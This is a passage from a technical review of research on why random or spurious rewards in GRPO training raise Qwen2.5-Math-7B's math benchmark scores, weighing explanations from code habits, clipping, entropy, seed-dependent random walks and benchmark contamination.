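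The published experiments banned code under the format, incorrect-label and ground-truth rewards, but not under the coin-toss reward. Adding the ban to the coin toss would make the reward depend on what the model writes, because answers with code would never get a reward and answers without it sometimes would.

### Repetition

The Qwen2.5-Math models also repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo models do. This affects their scores because an answer stuck in a loop may never reach a result. To test whether training could improve scores by reducing repetition, Shao and colleagues gave a rollout a reward of 0 if any string occurred more than ten times and 1 otherwise.

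This reward raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC. The other models barely improved or got worse. Like the reward for the word "python", this one did not depend on whether the answer was right.

Repetition complicates the case for code, because answers with code often don't loop. Part of the gap between 60.9 and 28.0 percent may therefore come from language answers that loop, rather than from any advantage of thinking in Python. If random rewards made loops rarer, both kinds of answer would improve, and language answers would have more to gain. That would also explain how the model improved on problems where it used language both before and after training. Shao and colleagues do not report how often the model repeated itself during the random-reward run, so this is a guess.

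### Models with known pretraining data

The training data of Qwen2.5-Math is undisclosed, so it is hard to prove that any of the model's habits came from pretraining. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models from scratch. They used general mathematical text and collections of solved problems with distinct styles. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with solutions in Python, OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million with code in a different layout, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million with solutions in ordinary language. Each collection has typical formatting, which makes it possible to tell from an answer which one the model is imitating.

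They then trained the models with correct rewards on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. During its first pass through the training questions, one model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three collections, began writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style programs. Its accuracy rose the most at the same time. Shao and colleagues propose that the same process occurred in Qwen2.5-Math, but here it was observed in a model whose pretraining is known.

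The style that takes over is not always the most common one at the start. In one model, 62 percent of the initial answers followed OpenMathInstruct1 and only 28 percent followed TinyGSM, but training converged on TinyGSM, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining mix, the initial proportions were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but training converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy fell. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify the worse of two habits even when every reward is correct, though in most of their experiments it amplified the best one.

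These experiments support the idea that training narrows a model to one pretrained style and that this narrowing can produce most of a gain. They do not show that random rewards would have the same effect. Correct rewards go more often to a more accurate style, so they can raise it from 28 percent of answers to nearly all of them. Random rewards go to every style at the same rate, so if they favour one, it must be for a reason other than accuracy, such as how common that style is.

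Zhao and colleagues also found gains that did not involve a change of style. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM still improved under reinforcement learning. As its accuracy rose, its programs more consistently followed the dataset's conventions, such as repeating the question in a comment block at the top and using the same type of quotation mark throughout.

### How much of the gain code can explain

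A simple calculation, which Shao and colleagues do not make, gives an idea of how far the switch to code can go. Let c be the share of answers with code, and suppose that the accuracy of each style stays where it was before training. The score is then

60.9 · c + 28.0 · (1 − c)

As the share of answers containing code (c) rises from 0.65 at the start to 0.956, the highest level seen with random rewards, the calculated score rises from 49.4 to 59.5. This increase of about 10 points is a little less than half of the 21.4 points the model actually gained. Even if every answer contained code, the calculated score would be at most 60.9, but the trained model reached 70.8.

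This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the model solves problems switched to code at its average rate for code. In the random-reward run, it solved 69 percent of them. If it solved the 175 problems it first answered in language at that rate, and the other 325 still at 60.9 percent, it would score about 64. That increase would be about two thirds of the gain, and the forced Python opening produced almost exactly the same score. But fewer loops or better endings may explain part of the 69 percent, so two thirds is closer to an upper limit on the contribution of code than to a best guess.

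That leaves at least seven points, some of which must come from higher accuracy on answers with code, not just from more frequent use of code. If 95.6 percent of the answers still contained code at step 300, only 22 of the 500 did not. Even if all 22 were right, the model would have needed to get at least 69 percent of the rest right to reach its final score, compared with 62 percent of answers with code at step 150. The model may have become more consistent in how it wrote and finished its programs, as the TinyGSM model did.

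Before training, the checker could not read one fifth of the model's answers, which is another likely source of the gain. If the model had got these right as often as the readable ones, its score would have been 13 points higher. Many of the unreadable answers may have been in language rather than code, so these 13 points may overlap with the gain from code and cannot simply be added to it.

The checker may have failed to read some outputs because the model stated its answer outside the box, where the checker did not look. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, tested for this in several pairs of base models and their trained successors, including two trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Among the outputs on MATH-500 and GSM8K that stated an answer, 96 to 97 percent had a box, both before and after training. Moving answers into the box therefore accounted for almost none of the gain on these tests.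 Lyu's percentages exclude outputs in which no answer could be found, so loops and unfinished solutions could still explain some of the checker's failures.

Readability also explains only part of the gain. The placeholder text added 19.4 points to the score but raised the share of readable answers only from 78.9 to 84.1 percent, so most of the gain must have come from better answers.

Experiments on other tasks also suggest that random rewards can amplify more than the habit of writing code. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had written no code on MATH-500, on logic puzzles. Its score on one type of puzzle, Operation, rose from 60.4 to 69.2 percent, but its scores on several other types fell. The researchers attribute the gain to the model's existing ability on Operation puzzles. *Checking the Checkers* (2026),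 a review of research on unreliable rewards, treats the amplified coding habit, contamination and the strength of the starting model as three explanations that still compete.

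## The view that the training algorithm turns noise into a direction

If random rewards reliably strengthen the habits a model already has, something other than the reward must favour those habits. Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clipping rule is responsible. Without clipping, the expected update under random rewards is zero. They calculated what clipping adds and argue that it pushes the model towards whatever it already tends to write.

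### What clipping does to a coin toss

Clipping has no effect on the first update from each batch, when every ratio ρ (a token's current probability divided by its old one) is still 1. By the later updates, some ratios have changed. Each update uses different rollouts, so the coin tosses for the current rollouts had little or no effect on those changes. The derivation therefore takes a token's current ratio as given and calculates how a coin toss changes it on average.

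Suppose that the rollout has a positive advantage A. The token's term in the GRPO objective is then

A · min(ρ, 1 + ε)

so the upward push disappears above 1 + ε. If A is negative, the term becomes

A · max(ρ, 1 − ε)

so the downward push disappears below 1 − ε.

| Ratio ρ | Push if A is positive | Push if A is negative | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − ε | up | none | up |
| Between the limits | up | down | none |
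| Above 1 + ε | none | down | down |

To put a size on the average, let μ be the probability of a positive advantage multiplied by the average positive advantage. Since advantages average zero, the negative ones contribute exactly −μ. With ∇ρ for the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the token's ratio, the expected push is

- +μ · ∇ρ, if ρ < 1 − ε
- 0, if 1 − ε ≤ ρ ≤ 1 + ε
- −μ · ∇ρ, if ρ > 1 + ε

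The clipping bias is the average of this over all tokens. For a fair coin and groups of sixteen, μ is about 0.48, half the typical advantage of 0.97. (The June 2025 version of the derivation has a reversed inequality sign in one intermediate line, but its final formula is correct.)

### From a pull backwards to a preference for common tokens

On its own, this formula pulls the model back towards the old policy. It lowers the probability of tokens whose probability has risen by more than 20 percent, and raises the probability of tokens whose probability has fallen by more than 20 percent. Shao and colleagues also say that the bias discourages the model from leaving the clipping range. Explaining a preference for common tokens requires a further step, which they illustrate with two tokens.

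The first token has an old probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach because no probability exceeds 1. The bias can therefore only push this token up, and does so if it falls below 0.68. The second token has an old probability of 0.02, so its limits are 0.024 and 0.016. A short run of lucky rewards takes it past 0.024, and the bias then pushes it back down. Because the bias limits the rise of rare tokens but not common ones, the model should produce what it already usually produces even more often.

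The example makes the conclusion plausible but does not prove it. The rare token also gets an upward correction below 0.016, which could cancel the downward one, and the common token may rarely fall far enough to get any correction. A model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, and the common token's logit has to drop by about 1.0, relative to the others, before its probability reaches 0.68. The rare token reaches its upper limit after a rise of 0.19 and its lower limit after a fall of 0.23. Most clipping should therefore happen to rare tokens, and its overall effect depends on which limit they cross more often. The upper limit is a little closer, which slightly favours the downward correction.

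Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this missing step for a simplified model that has a separate parameter for every token in every context. They looked at the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Under random rewards, one version of their result makes the change in entropy roughly proportional to

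p_low · (S_low − H) − p_high · (S_high − H)

Here p_low is the probability that the next token has fallen below the lower limit, and S_low is the average surprise (negative log probability) of such tokens. p_high and S_high are the same quantities for tokens above the upper limit. H is the entropy, or the average surprise over all tokens. A pretrained model puts most of the probability on a few tokens, so the clipped tokens tend to be rarer than average and both brackets are positive. The upper limit then lowers entropy, because it removes upward pushes on rare tokens and leaves the downward ones. The lower limit does the reverse.

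Clipping therefore has two opposing effects, and the usual symmetric limits do not determine in advance which is stronger. In practice, the effect of the upper limit seems to be stronger. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with correct rewards on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. With both thresholds at 0.2, entropy fell steadily and the model did poorly on the test problems. Raising only the upper threshold to 0.28 or more increased entropy and greatly improved test accuracy. This supports the link between clipping and habit that Shao and colleagues' explanation depends on, although in this experiment the model did worse when its outputs became more concentrated.

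### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards without clipping, which they prevented in three ways. The first was to delete the clipping term from the objective. The second was to enlarge the mini-batch to all 1,024 rollouts, so that the program made only one update per batch and every ratio stayed at 1. The third was to keep mini-batches of 128 rollouts but sample only 128 rollouts at a time, which also gave one update per batch.

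With clipping, the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers rose during training, and so did the model's use of code and its MATH-500 score. Without clipping, the average token probability stayed roughly level, and none of the three runs in the main comparison reproduced the gain within 650 steps.

Repeating the experiment with several random seeds, which determine the sampled answers and the coin tosses, gave less clear results. Runs with clipping improved consistently. Scores from runs without clipping varied widely, and although some were high, the average did not improve meaningfully. Scores from runs with adjusted batch sizes varied little.

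The scores in those runs might have stayed within that narrow band whether or not clipping matters, because the runs also made eight times fewer updates than standard runs. They made 200 updates in the 200 steps of the multi-seed comparison, as many as a standard run makes in 25 steps, and random rewards are slow to take effect even in standard runs. If the updates were independent random steps of equal size, the distance a model moved would grow with the square root of their number, so eight times fewer updates would move it only about a third as far.

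Deleting the clipping term is the fairer test because it leaves the number of updates unchanged. The results suggest that clipping makes gains more dependable, but that a model can gain without it. Mao and colleagues similarly conclude that clipping may affect stability without being necessary for every gain.

### Algorithms without clipping

In a 2025 research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test whether training algorithms follow the true gradient of the expected reward, which is zero when the rewards are random. They compared PPO and GRPO, which both clip, with RLOO and REBEL, which don't. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. REBEL uses regression to fit the difference in reward between two answers.

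Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with random rewards left its score flat under RLOO and REBEL. Those two algorithms raised the score only when the rewards were correct. Under PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed the score considerably, but not always in the same direction. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

GRPO also differs from RLOO in that it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division cannot turn coin-toss rewards into a consistent direction, because the expected advantage is zero with or without it. But it roughly doubles the size of the advantages when the coin is fair, so RLOO's scores may have stayed flat partly because its advantages were smaller.

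Oertell and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a two-armed bandit, a problem without language in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. Both options had the same expected reward, so there was nothing to learn. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, did not push the learner towards either option, but GRPO pushed it towards whichever option it had been more likely to choose at the start.

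The bandit is the clearest demonstration that an algorithm of this kind can favour existing habits, because it involves no pretraining, code or mathematics. It does not establish that the drift is strong enough to explain the gains in a language model. If the drift were that strong, and the dominant habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were a good one, GRPO should have improved the model with every seed, which it did not. However, the RLOO runs suggest that clipping matters, because RLOO also receives a random push at every update and its scores stayed flat.

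### How small the clipping effect is

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping supplies no useful signal. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with the same questions and main settings as Shao and colleagues, but used the training library verl and its default prompt. Clipping affected about 0.1 percent of tokens on average and never more than 0.2 percent.

They then compared the size of its contribution with that of everything else. For one rollout, the unclipped part of the objective is

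N = Σ ρ_t · A

where the sum runs over the rollout's tokens. Let C be the amount by which clipping at the upper limit changes this sum. For groups of sixteen, answers of 4,096 tokens and a clipping rate of 0.1 percent, they proved that the average size of N is at least 17 times the average size of C. They conclude that the bias is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal.

This bound compares the sizes of the two terms but ignores their signs. The unclipped term is large in any single update, but when rewards are coin tosses, its pushes average to zero. A much smaller clipping term could still matter if it kept pushing in the same direction. After n updates, random pushes of size 1 add up to about √n, while steady pushes of size b add up to n · b. The steady total overtakes the random one once n exceeds 1/b².

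With b at 1/17, the highest value the bound would allow if it applied directly to these pushes, the steady push overtakes the random ones after 289 updates. A run of 300 steps makes 2,400 updates, enough for any steady push larger than about 2 percent of a random one to come out ahead. A ratio of 17 to 1 is therefore not enough to rule clipping out. But the calculation doesn't show that clipping matters, because the bound concerns terms of the objective and not the resulting parameter changes, the real contribution may be far below the maximum, and clipping on different tokens may partly cancel.

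The training runs are more direct evidence against this view. Chen and colleagues did several runs with and without clipping, and scores on MATH-500 often rose without it and could fall with it. They also trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model already trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its score from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps. Around step 150, the updates grew out of control and performance dropped sharply, the kind of failure clipping is meant to prevent.

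These results confirm that clipping is not necessary for a gain. They conflict with Shao and colleagues' results on whether clipping makes gains dependable, and neither study explains why. The two teams used different software and different prompts, and either difference could be the cause. The scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B are known to depend heavily on the prompt.

### Why lower entropy is not enough

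Chen and colleagues agree that clipping changes the model. Under random rewards, the policy entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping, so its answers became more alike, but rose without clipping. They describe clipping as regularisation that limits how far the model's behaviour moves from what it was before and, as a side effect, makes the model more predictable.

Entropy can change without clipping even though the average push is zero. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a logit of about 2.2. A random push that raises the logit by 1 increases the probability to 0.96, while one that lowers it by 1 reduces the probability to 0.77. If the two pushes are equally likely, they average zero, but the average probability falls to 0.86 and the average entropy rises slightly.

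Chen and colleagues derived the general form of this effect. To a good approximation, the expected change in entropy from one unclipped update is

−c · Φ · η²

where η is the step size, c is (1 − 2^(1−G)) / G for groups of G answers, and Φ depends on how unevenly the model divides its probability. For two answers with probabilities β and 1 − β,

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) · log(β / (1 − β))

This is positive when β lies between 0.176 and 0.824. Random updates therefore tend to make a fairly even choice more lopsided, but they tend to even out a choice that is already very lopsided. Language models are often very sure of the next token, so the second effect fits the rising entropy in the unclipped runs.

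Falling entropy could still explain the gains from clipped training, because other researchers have raised scores by reducing entropy on purpose. Entropy minimisation trains a model directly to vary its outputs less, without checking any answers. Confidence-based rewards do something similar within reinforcement learning. One method, EMPO, sets rewards so that the model's answers to a question vary less in meaning. Chen and colleagues say that two 2025 papers, one by Agarwal and colleagues and one by Gao and colleagues, reported substantial gains from minimising entropy.

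These methods are designed to favour answers the model is already likely to give, so if its most likely answers are mostly right, its accuracy goes up. Park and colleagues argue that random rewards work the same way in many model families, with clipping in place of an explicit entropy objective. Shao and colleagues caution that several of the papers on confidence and entropy based their conclusions mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

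Concentrating probability on a model's most common answers can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on how often those answers are correct. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time, and gives the same wrong answer in all other attempts. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will always get the first question right and the second wrong. Its entropy falls to zero, but its average accuracy stays at 50 percent. Accuracy rises only if there are more questions of the first kind than the second. The effect is smaller when a test always uses the model's most likely token, because making that token even more likely doesn't change the output.

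Chen and colleagues found this dependence in training. When they replaced the usual questions with harder ones from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress in 20 passes through the data, and its score moved like a random walk. They also describe a run in which the model reached very low entropy without becoming more accurate. In their unclipped runs, accuracy could improve while entropy rose. They conclude that lower entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain.

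*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), a later study, reports a more extreme example. It varied the training questions while keeping the rewards random, using random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of coin tosses. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 100 math questions, its entropy stayed low and its scores on MATH and AMC rose. When it trained on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high. The model barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC.

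The same experiment on an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model contradicts the link between low entropy and better scores that those two runs suggest. When the model was trained on 100 math questions, its entropy fell slightly, but its accuracy on the math test GSM8K dropped from 86 to about 32 percent by step 400. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. When it was trained on 10,000 mixed prompts, its entropy rose and all three scores collapsed.

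Clay and colleagues explain that a model samples its most likely answers most often, so by chance these answers receive the most rewards. But in an algorithm that subtracts the group's average, they also receive the most penalties, so sampling frequency alone cannot produce a direction. Clay and colleagues' comparison changes both the subject and the number of prompts, and they suspect that repeating the same few questions pushes a model back towards its usual behavior.

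Clipping may not have affected the OLMo runs. Clay and colleagues describe them as fully on-policy, meaning the model learned from rollouts it had just generated. If the program made only one update per batch, clipping had no effect, and something else must have caused the fall in entropy.

### A random walk that depends on the seed

Without a consistent push from clipping, what remains is a long series of random pushes. These can still change a model a great deal. Mao and colleagues calculated their spread under fair-coin rewards. For a given prompt, the unclipped update has a covariance of

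((1 − 2^(1−G)) / G) · F

where F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's possible answers pull its parameters in different directions. The coin affects only the first factor. F depends on the model and the prompt, so the same coin can send two models, or one model trained on two sets of questions, on very different random walks. That fits the contrast Clay and colleagues found between narrow and broad prompts, though the formula doesn't predict which prompts will help.

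Random pushes can also shift a model's average behaviour, as they did with the probability of 0.9 above. In general, the expected change depends on the spread of the pushes and on how behaviour curves in response to them. Mao and colleagues stress that this change can be positive or negative. They also warn that accuracy does not change smoothly when test answers are generated by taking the most likely token at each step, so the formula is only a rough guide to scores.

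Their own experiments show how much the result can depend on the seed. They trained an early mid-training version of OLMo 2 on generated arithmetic problems, with random rewards and eight different seeds. The model started at 13.5 percent and gained 26.8 points on average, but most of that gain came from four runs that ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. The overall average implies that the other four averaged between 8 and 17 percent, close to where they began. Across twelve mid-training versions of the model, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average.

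When results vary this much, reporting only the best run would make the effect look large. Mao and colleagues point out that choosing one of eight runs by its test score reveals at most three bits of information about the right answers, but even one bit can be enough to distinguish an excellent run from a poor one. Such selection is unlikely to explain the main result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because Shao and colleagues reported scores from a fixed step and saw gains with several seeds.

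In their run with a reward probability of 0.001, only about one of the 64 groups in each step carries any signal, so clipping has few chances to take effect. Suppose that exactly one group carries a signal, and that the program uses its sixteen answers in the same update. The earlier updates in that step have advantages of zero, so the model has not moved and every ratio is still 1 when the program reaches that group. The later updates also have advantages of zero, so clipping has nothing to remove. Clipping can take effect in the quarter or so of steps with two or more such groups, and the optimiser's momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward, may move some ratios in the other steps. Clipping should still be much rarer than with a fair coin, yet the score rose about as much as it did with the other probabilities. This is hard to explain if the direction comes mainly from clipping.

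A random walk, by contrast, easily explains why runs differ, but not why so many of Shao and colleagues' runs rose and then stayed high. They may have stayed high because, when a model's answers are nearly all alike, F is small and so are the random pushes. For a choice between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the variance of the push is proportional to p · (1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A model that happens to become consistent would then tend to stay consistent, although optimisers that rescale small updates would weaken this effect.

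The rise would be unsurprising if most changes to the untrained model improved its score. This is plausible for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the meaningless placeholder text raised its score a lot without any training.

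## The view that the model recalled test questions it had seen

Wu and colleagues argued in July 2025 that almost any change might improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score if the model had already seen the test. The AAAI conference published their paper in March 2026. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on a huge amount of web text, and public sites such as GitHub hold copies of benchmark questions with their official solutions. On this view, random rewards teach the model nothing, and its score rises because training makes it retrieve memorised answers.

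Wu and colleagues also considered a rival hypothesis, that Qwen is strong enough at mathematics that even noisy updates help it. In that case, random rewards should also help on new questions, whereas gains that come from memory should vanish there. To test this, they looked for signs of leaked questions and then trained the model on problems it could not have seen.

### Finishing the question

To check for recall, researchers cut off test questions partway and let the model continue. They measured how often it wrote the rest of the question word for word, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer even though the prompt didn't include the full question.

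One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given this opening, about 40 percent of the question, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly: "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" It then reasoned to the correct answer, 7 (n must divide 24, which has seven divisors greater than 1). Llama 3.1 8B continued the same opening with a different, multiple-choice question about divisors.

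The table gives the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the Llama 3.1 8B base model when they saw the first 60 percent of each question.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen: exact completion | Qwen: correct answer | Llama: exact completion | Llama: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
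| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Given the first 40 percent of each MATH-500 question, Qwen completed 39.2 percent of the questions, compared with 0.6 percent for Llama. Some endings are easy to guess, but Llama's low rate suggests that guessing explains little of Qwen's result. Qwen completed none of the questions on AIME 2025 or on the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5. Qwen very likely saw many of the MATH-500 questions in training.

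The answer test is harder to interpret. Llama's score of 2.4 percent is weak evidence about its memory, because it solved only 1.6 percent of the full questions in this setup. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a better comparison because it solved 43.6 percent of the full questions. It still gave the right answer to 15.0 percent of those cut at 60 percent, so either some answers can be guessed or some questions leaked to Llama as well.

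Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 44 of the 83 AMC questions correctly when given the full text, and 36 when given only the first 40 percent of each question. On AIME 2024, it answered four of 30 correctly in both cases. If it had relied on the text it was given, its scores should have dropped far more.

A model can remember a question without remembering its answer and then solve it in the ordinary way, and Qwen's continuations often contained coherent reasoning or valid Python code. Qwen completed the text of about 273 of the 500 MATH questions, while random rewards added about 107 correct answers in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Memory could therefore account for the whole gain, but these totals do not show how many of the 107 were questions the model remembered.

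Earlier exposure to the test questions is also not enough for random rewards to raise a model's scores. When given the first 60 percent of each question, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2 percent of the MATH-500 questions and 33.7 percent of the AMC questions, far more than Llama. Yet random rewards did not raise its scores in the original experiments.

The completion test can also miss leaks. The base version of Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba's next model family, completed 32.0 percent of the MATH-500 questions, but the version trained further as an assistant completed only 5.8 percent. The assistant probably still has most of those questions memorized and probably tends to respond to a fragment instead of continuing it. A low completion rate is therefore weaker evidence of clean training data for an assistant than for a base model.

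### Training on new arithmetic problems

For questions that could not have leaked, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions, and called the resulting dataset RandomCalculation. The program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with n steps, it joins two shorter ones, whose steps add up to n − 1, by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. It chooses the expressions and the operation at random. The dataset has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

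45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

Before any training on these calculation problems, the Qwen2.5 models generally did worse as the number of steps grew, as one would expect if they were calculating the answers and not remembering them.

Because a model rarely gets every decimal right, the usual ground-truth reward would almost never reward anything. Wu and colleagues found that this made training unstable, so they used a graded reward instead. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward is

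r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 gets 0.9998, an answer of 8590 gets about 0.50, and an answer of 0 gets nothing. An answer that is 10 percent off still gets 0.45. An average reward of 0.5 can therefore mean that half the answers are exact or that nearly all of them are roughly right.

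Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 problems for training and 300 for validation each time. They compared the correct, graded reward with random rewards, rewards based on incorrect labels, and an inverted reward that gave the best answers the least.

With the correct reward, performance rose steadily on both sets and passed the untrained model's score when only the best of its 16 attempts at each problem counted. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learned to combine single steps it could already do accurately into longer calculations. With random and incorrect-label rewards, training was unstable, and the model stayed near its starting level or improved slightly. The researchers attribute the slight gains to learning the answer format, and the gains faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. The inverted reward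 made performance collapse quickly.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not exceed its own best-of-16 level even with correct rewards, and spurious rewards pushed it below its starting score. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen really is better at mathematics. But random rewards did not help Qwen on new problems, so they conclude that leaked test questions, rather than this strength, are the main reason for its gains on MATH-500.

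But RandomCalculation problems, besides being newer, require different work from MATH-500 problems. In a competition problem like those in MATH-500, the model has to find a method, and writing a program can replace several lines of algebra where it might make a mistake. The answer is often a short number. A RandomCalculation problem already gives the whole calculation. Translating it into Python mostly restates it, and the model still has to predict a long decimal without running the program. Writing code more often may not help here, so random rewards could fail to raise scores on these problems even if the amplification view were right about MATH-500.

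The two experiments also used different questions. Shao and colleagues trained on thousands of varied math problems and tested on others, while Wu and colleagues trained and tested on a single narrow type. The Wu experiment is good evidence that random rewards don't help a strong model with every kind of mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they amplify a habit that is useful only for some problems.

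A cleaner comparison would keep the training and the type of problem the same and change only the age of the test. Comparing AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 comes closest to this. Scores rose less on the 2025 test, which fits the recall view, though that test may also be harder. However, Mao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the scores of some OLMo models on newly generated problems, so leaked questions cannot explain every gain.

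### Comparing answers before and after training

Wu and colleagues also measured how much training changed the model's answers. They used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The score is 1 for identical texts.

| Reward | MATH-500 | RandomCalculation, 5 steps | RandomCalculation, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
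| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Incorrect label | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

The answers on MATH-500 changed much less than those on RandomCalculation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was also smaller on MATH-500. It measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to every possible next token, and is zero if they agree completely. Wu and colleagues take the smaller change as a sign that the model was retrieving stored solutions. They add that correct rewards changed its answers more than spurious ones did, which suggests that correct rewards led it to find new ways to reason.

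This evidence is weak. Answers on RandomCalculation are full of long decimals, and one different digit early in a calculation changes most of the numbers after it, so overlap there is likely to be low whether or not the model remembers anything about MATH-500. Random rewards might also leave answers more alike because they push the model in no consistent direction.

Wu and colleagues also looked at the probabilities of the digits in final answers, using 100 problems from each dataset. On MATH-500 these were high both before and after training with random rewards, while on ten-step calculations they were more spread out. One would expect high probabilities from memorised answers, but also at the end of a good derivation, where the last line often repeats a number the model has just worked out.

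To explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers, Wu and colleagues borrow the argument that clipping favours tokens that are already very likely. They don't expect clipping to help on ten-step calculations, because they put the typical probability there at about 0.5 and expect tokens to stay mostly between the clipping limits. Because their account relies on clipping, it has the same weaknesses as the clipping explanation. Leaked questions can explain why the model could improve on MATH-500, but not why random rewards would reliably produce that improvement.

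### Searching for the memory inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the recall mechanism in the model's internal computations. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards. They labeled questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, and questions it got right both times as stable.

They first measured perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of T tokens it is

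PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p_t)

where p_t is the probability the model gave to token t. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means it was on average as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. As training with incorrect labels went on, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the question, rose. On LiveMathBench both stayed high. In Llama and OLMo both rose.

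Yan and colleagues call this rise in perplexity on questions and fall in perplexity on answers the "Perplexity Paradox", and conclude that the model was forming a shortcut from questions to memorised answers. The rise is not very surprising, since the model is never trained to predict questions. The fall fits the recall view, but perplexity on correct answers would also fall if the model had become better at producing them for another reason.

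Yan and colleagues then tried to locate the shortcut in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by copying internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, a layer at a time, and checking how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Each of the model's 28 layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network called an MLP, which interpretability researchers often treat as a store of facts. Copying MLP activations restored more accuracy than copying attention activations. The effect stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

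In a separate test, they replaced parts of each MLP with averaged or random weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For two of the three weight matrices, the predictions changed most around layers 21 and 22. They also found that the internal paths of leaked and stable questions separated most in layers 18 to 20.

A technique called the logit lens shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. Yan and colleagues applied it to two attempts at one question whose answer is 4. In the successful attempt, an early signal appeared at layer 19, and the MLP in layer 23 then pushed strongly towards "4". In the failed attempt, which ended in 3, layers 23 to 25 still pushed towards "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker. From all these tests, they conclude that layers 18 to 20, which they call the "Functional Anchor", trigger the retrieval of a memorised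 answer, and that later layers, which they call the "Structural Adapters", adapt the model's internal state to it.

To check this, they put the MLP weights from before training back into some layers of the trained model. The table gives its accuracy on leaked questions, in percent.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 98 | 88 |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
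| Layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |
| Only layers 21–22 keep their training | 80 | 32 |
| Untrained | 78 | 50 |

Resetting three layers removed 12 of the 20 points gained on these MATH-500 questions and hardly changed accuracy on the stable questions, so these layers matter for the gain. But when only layers 18 to 22 kept their training, the model scored 46 percent on MinervaMath, less than the untrained model. The proposed circuit therefore cannot produce the gain by itself. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut is partly spread over other layers.

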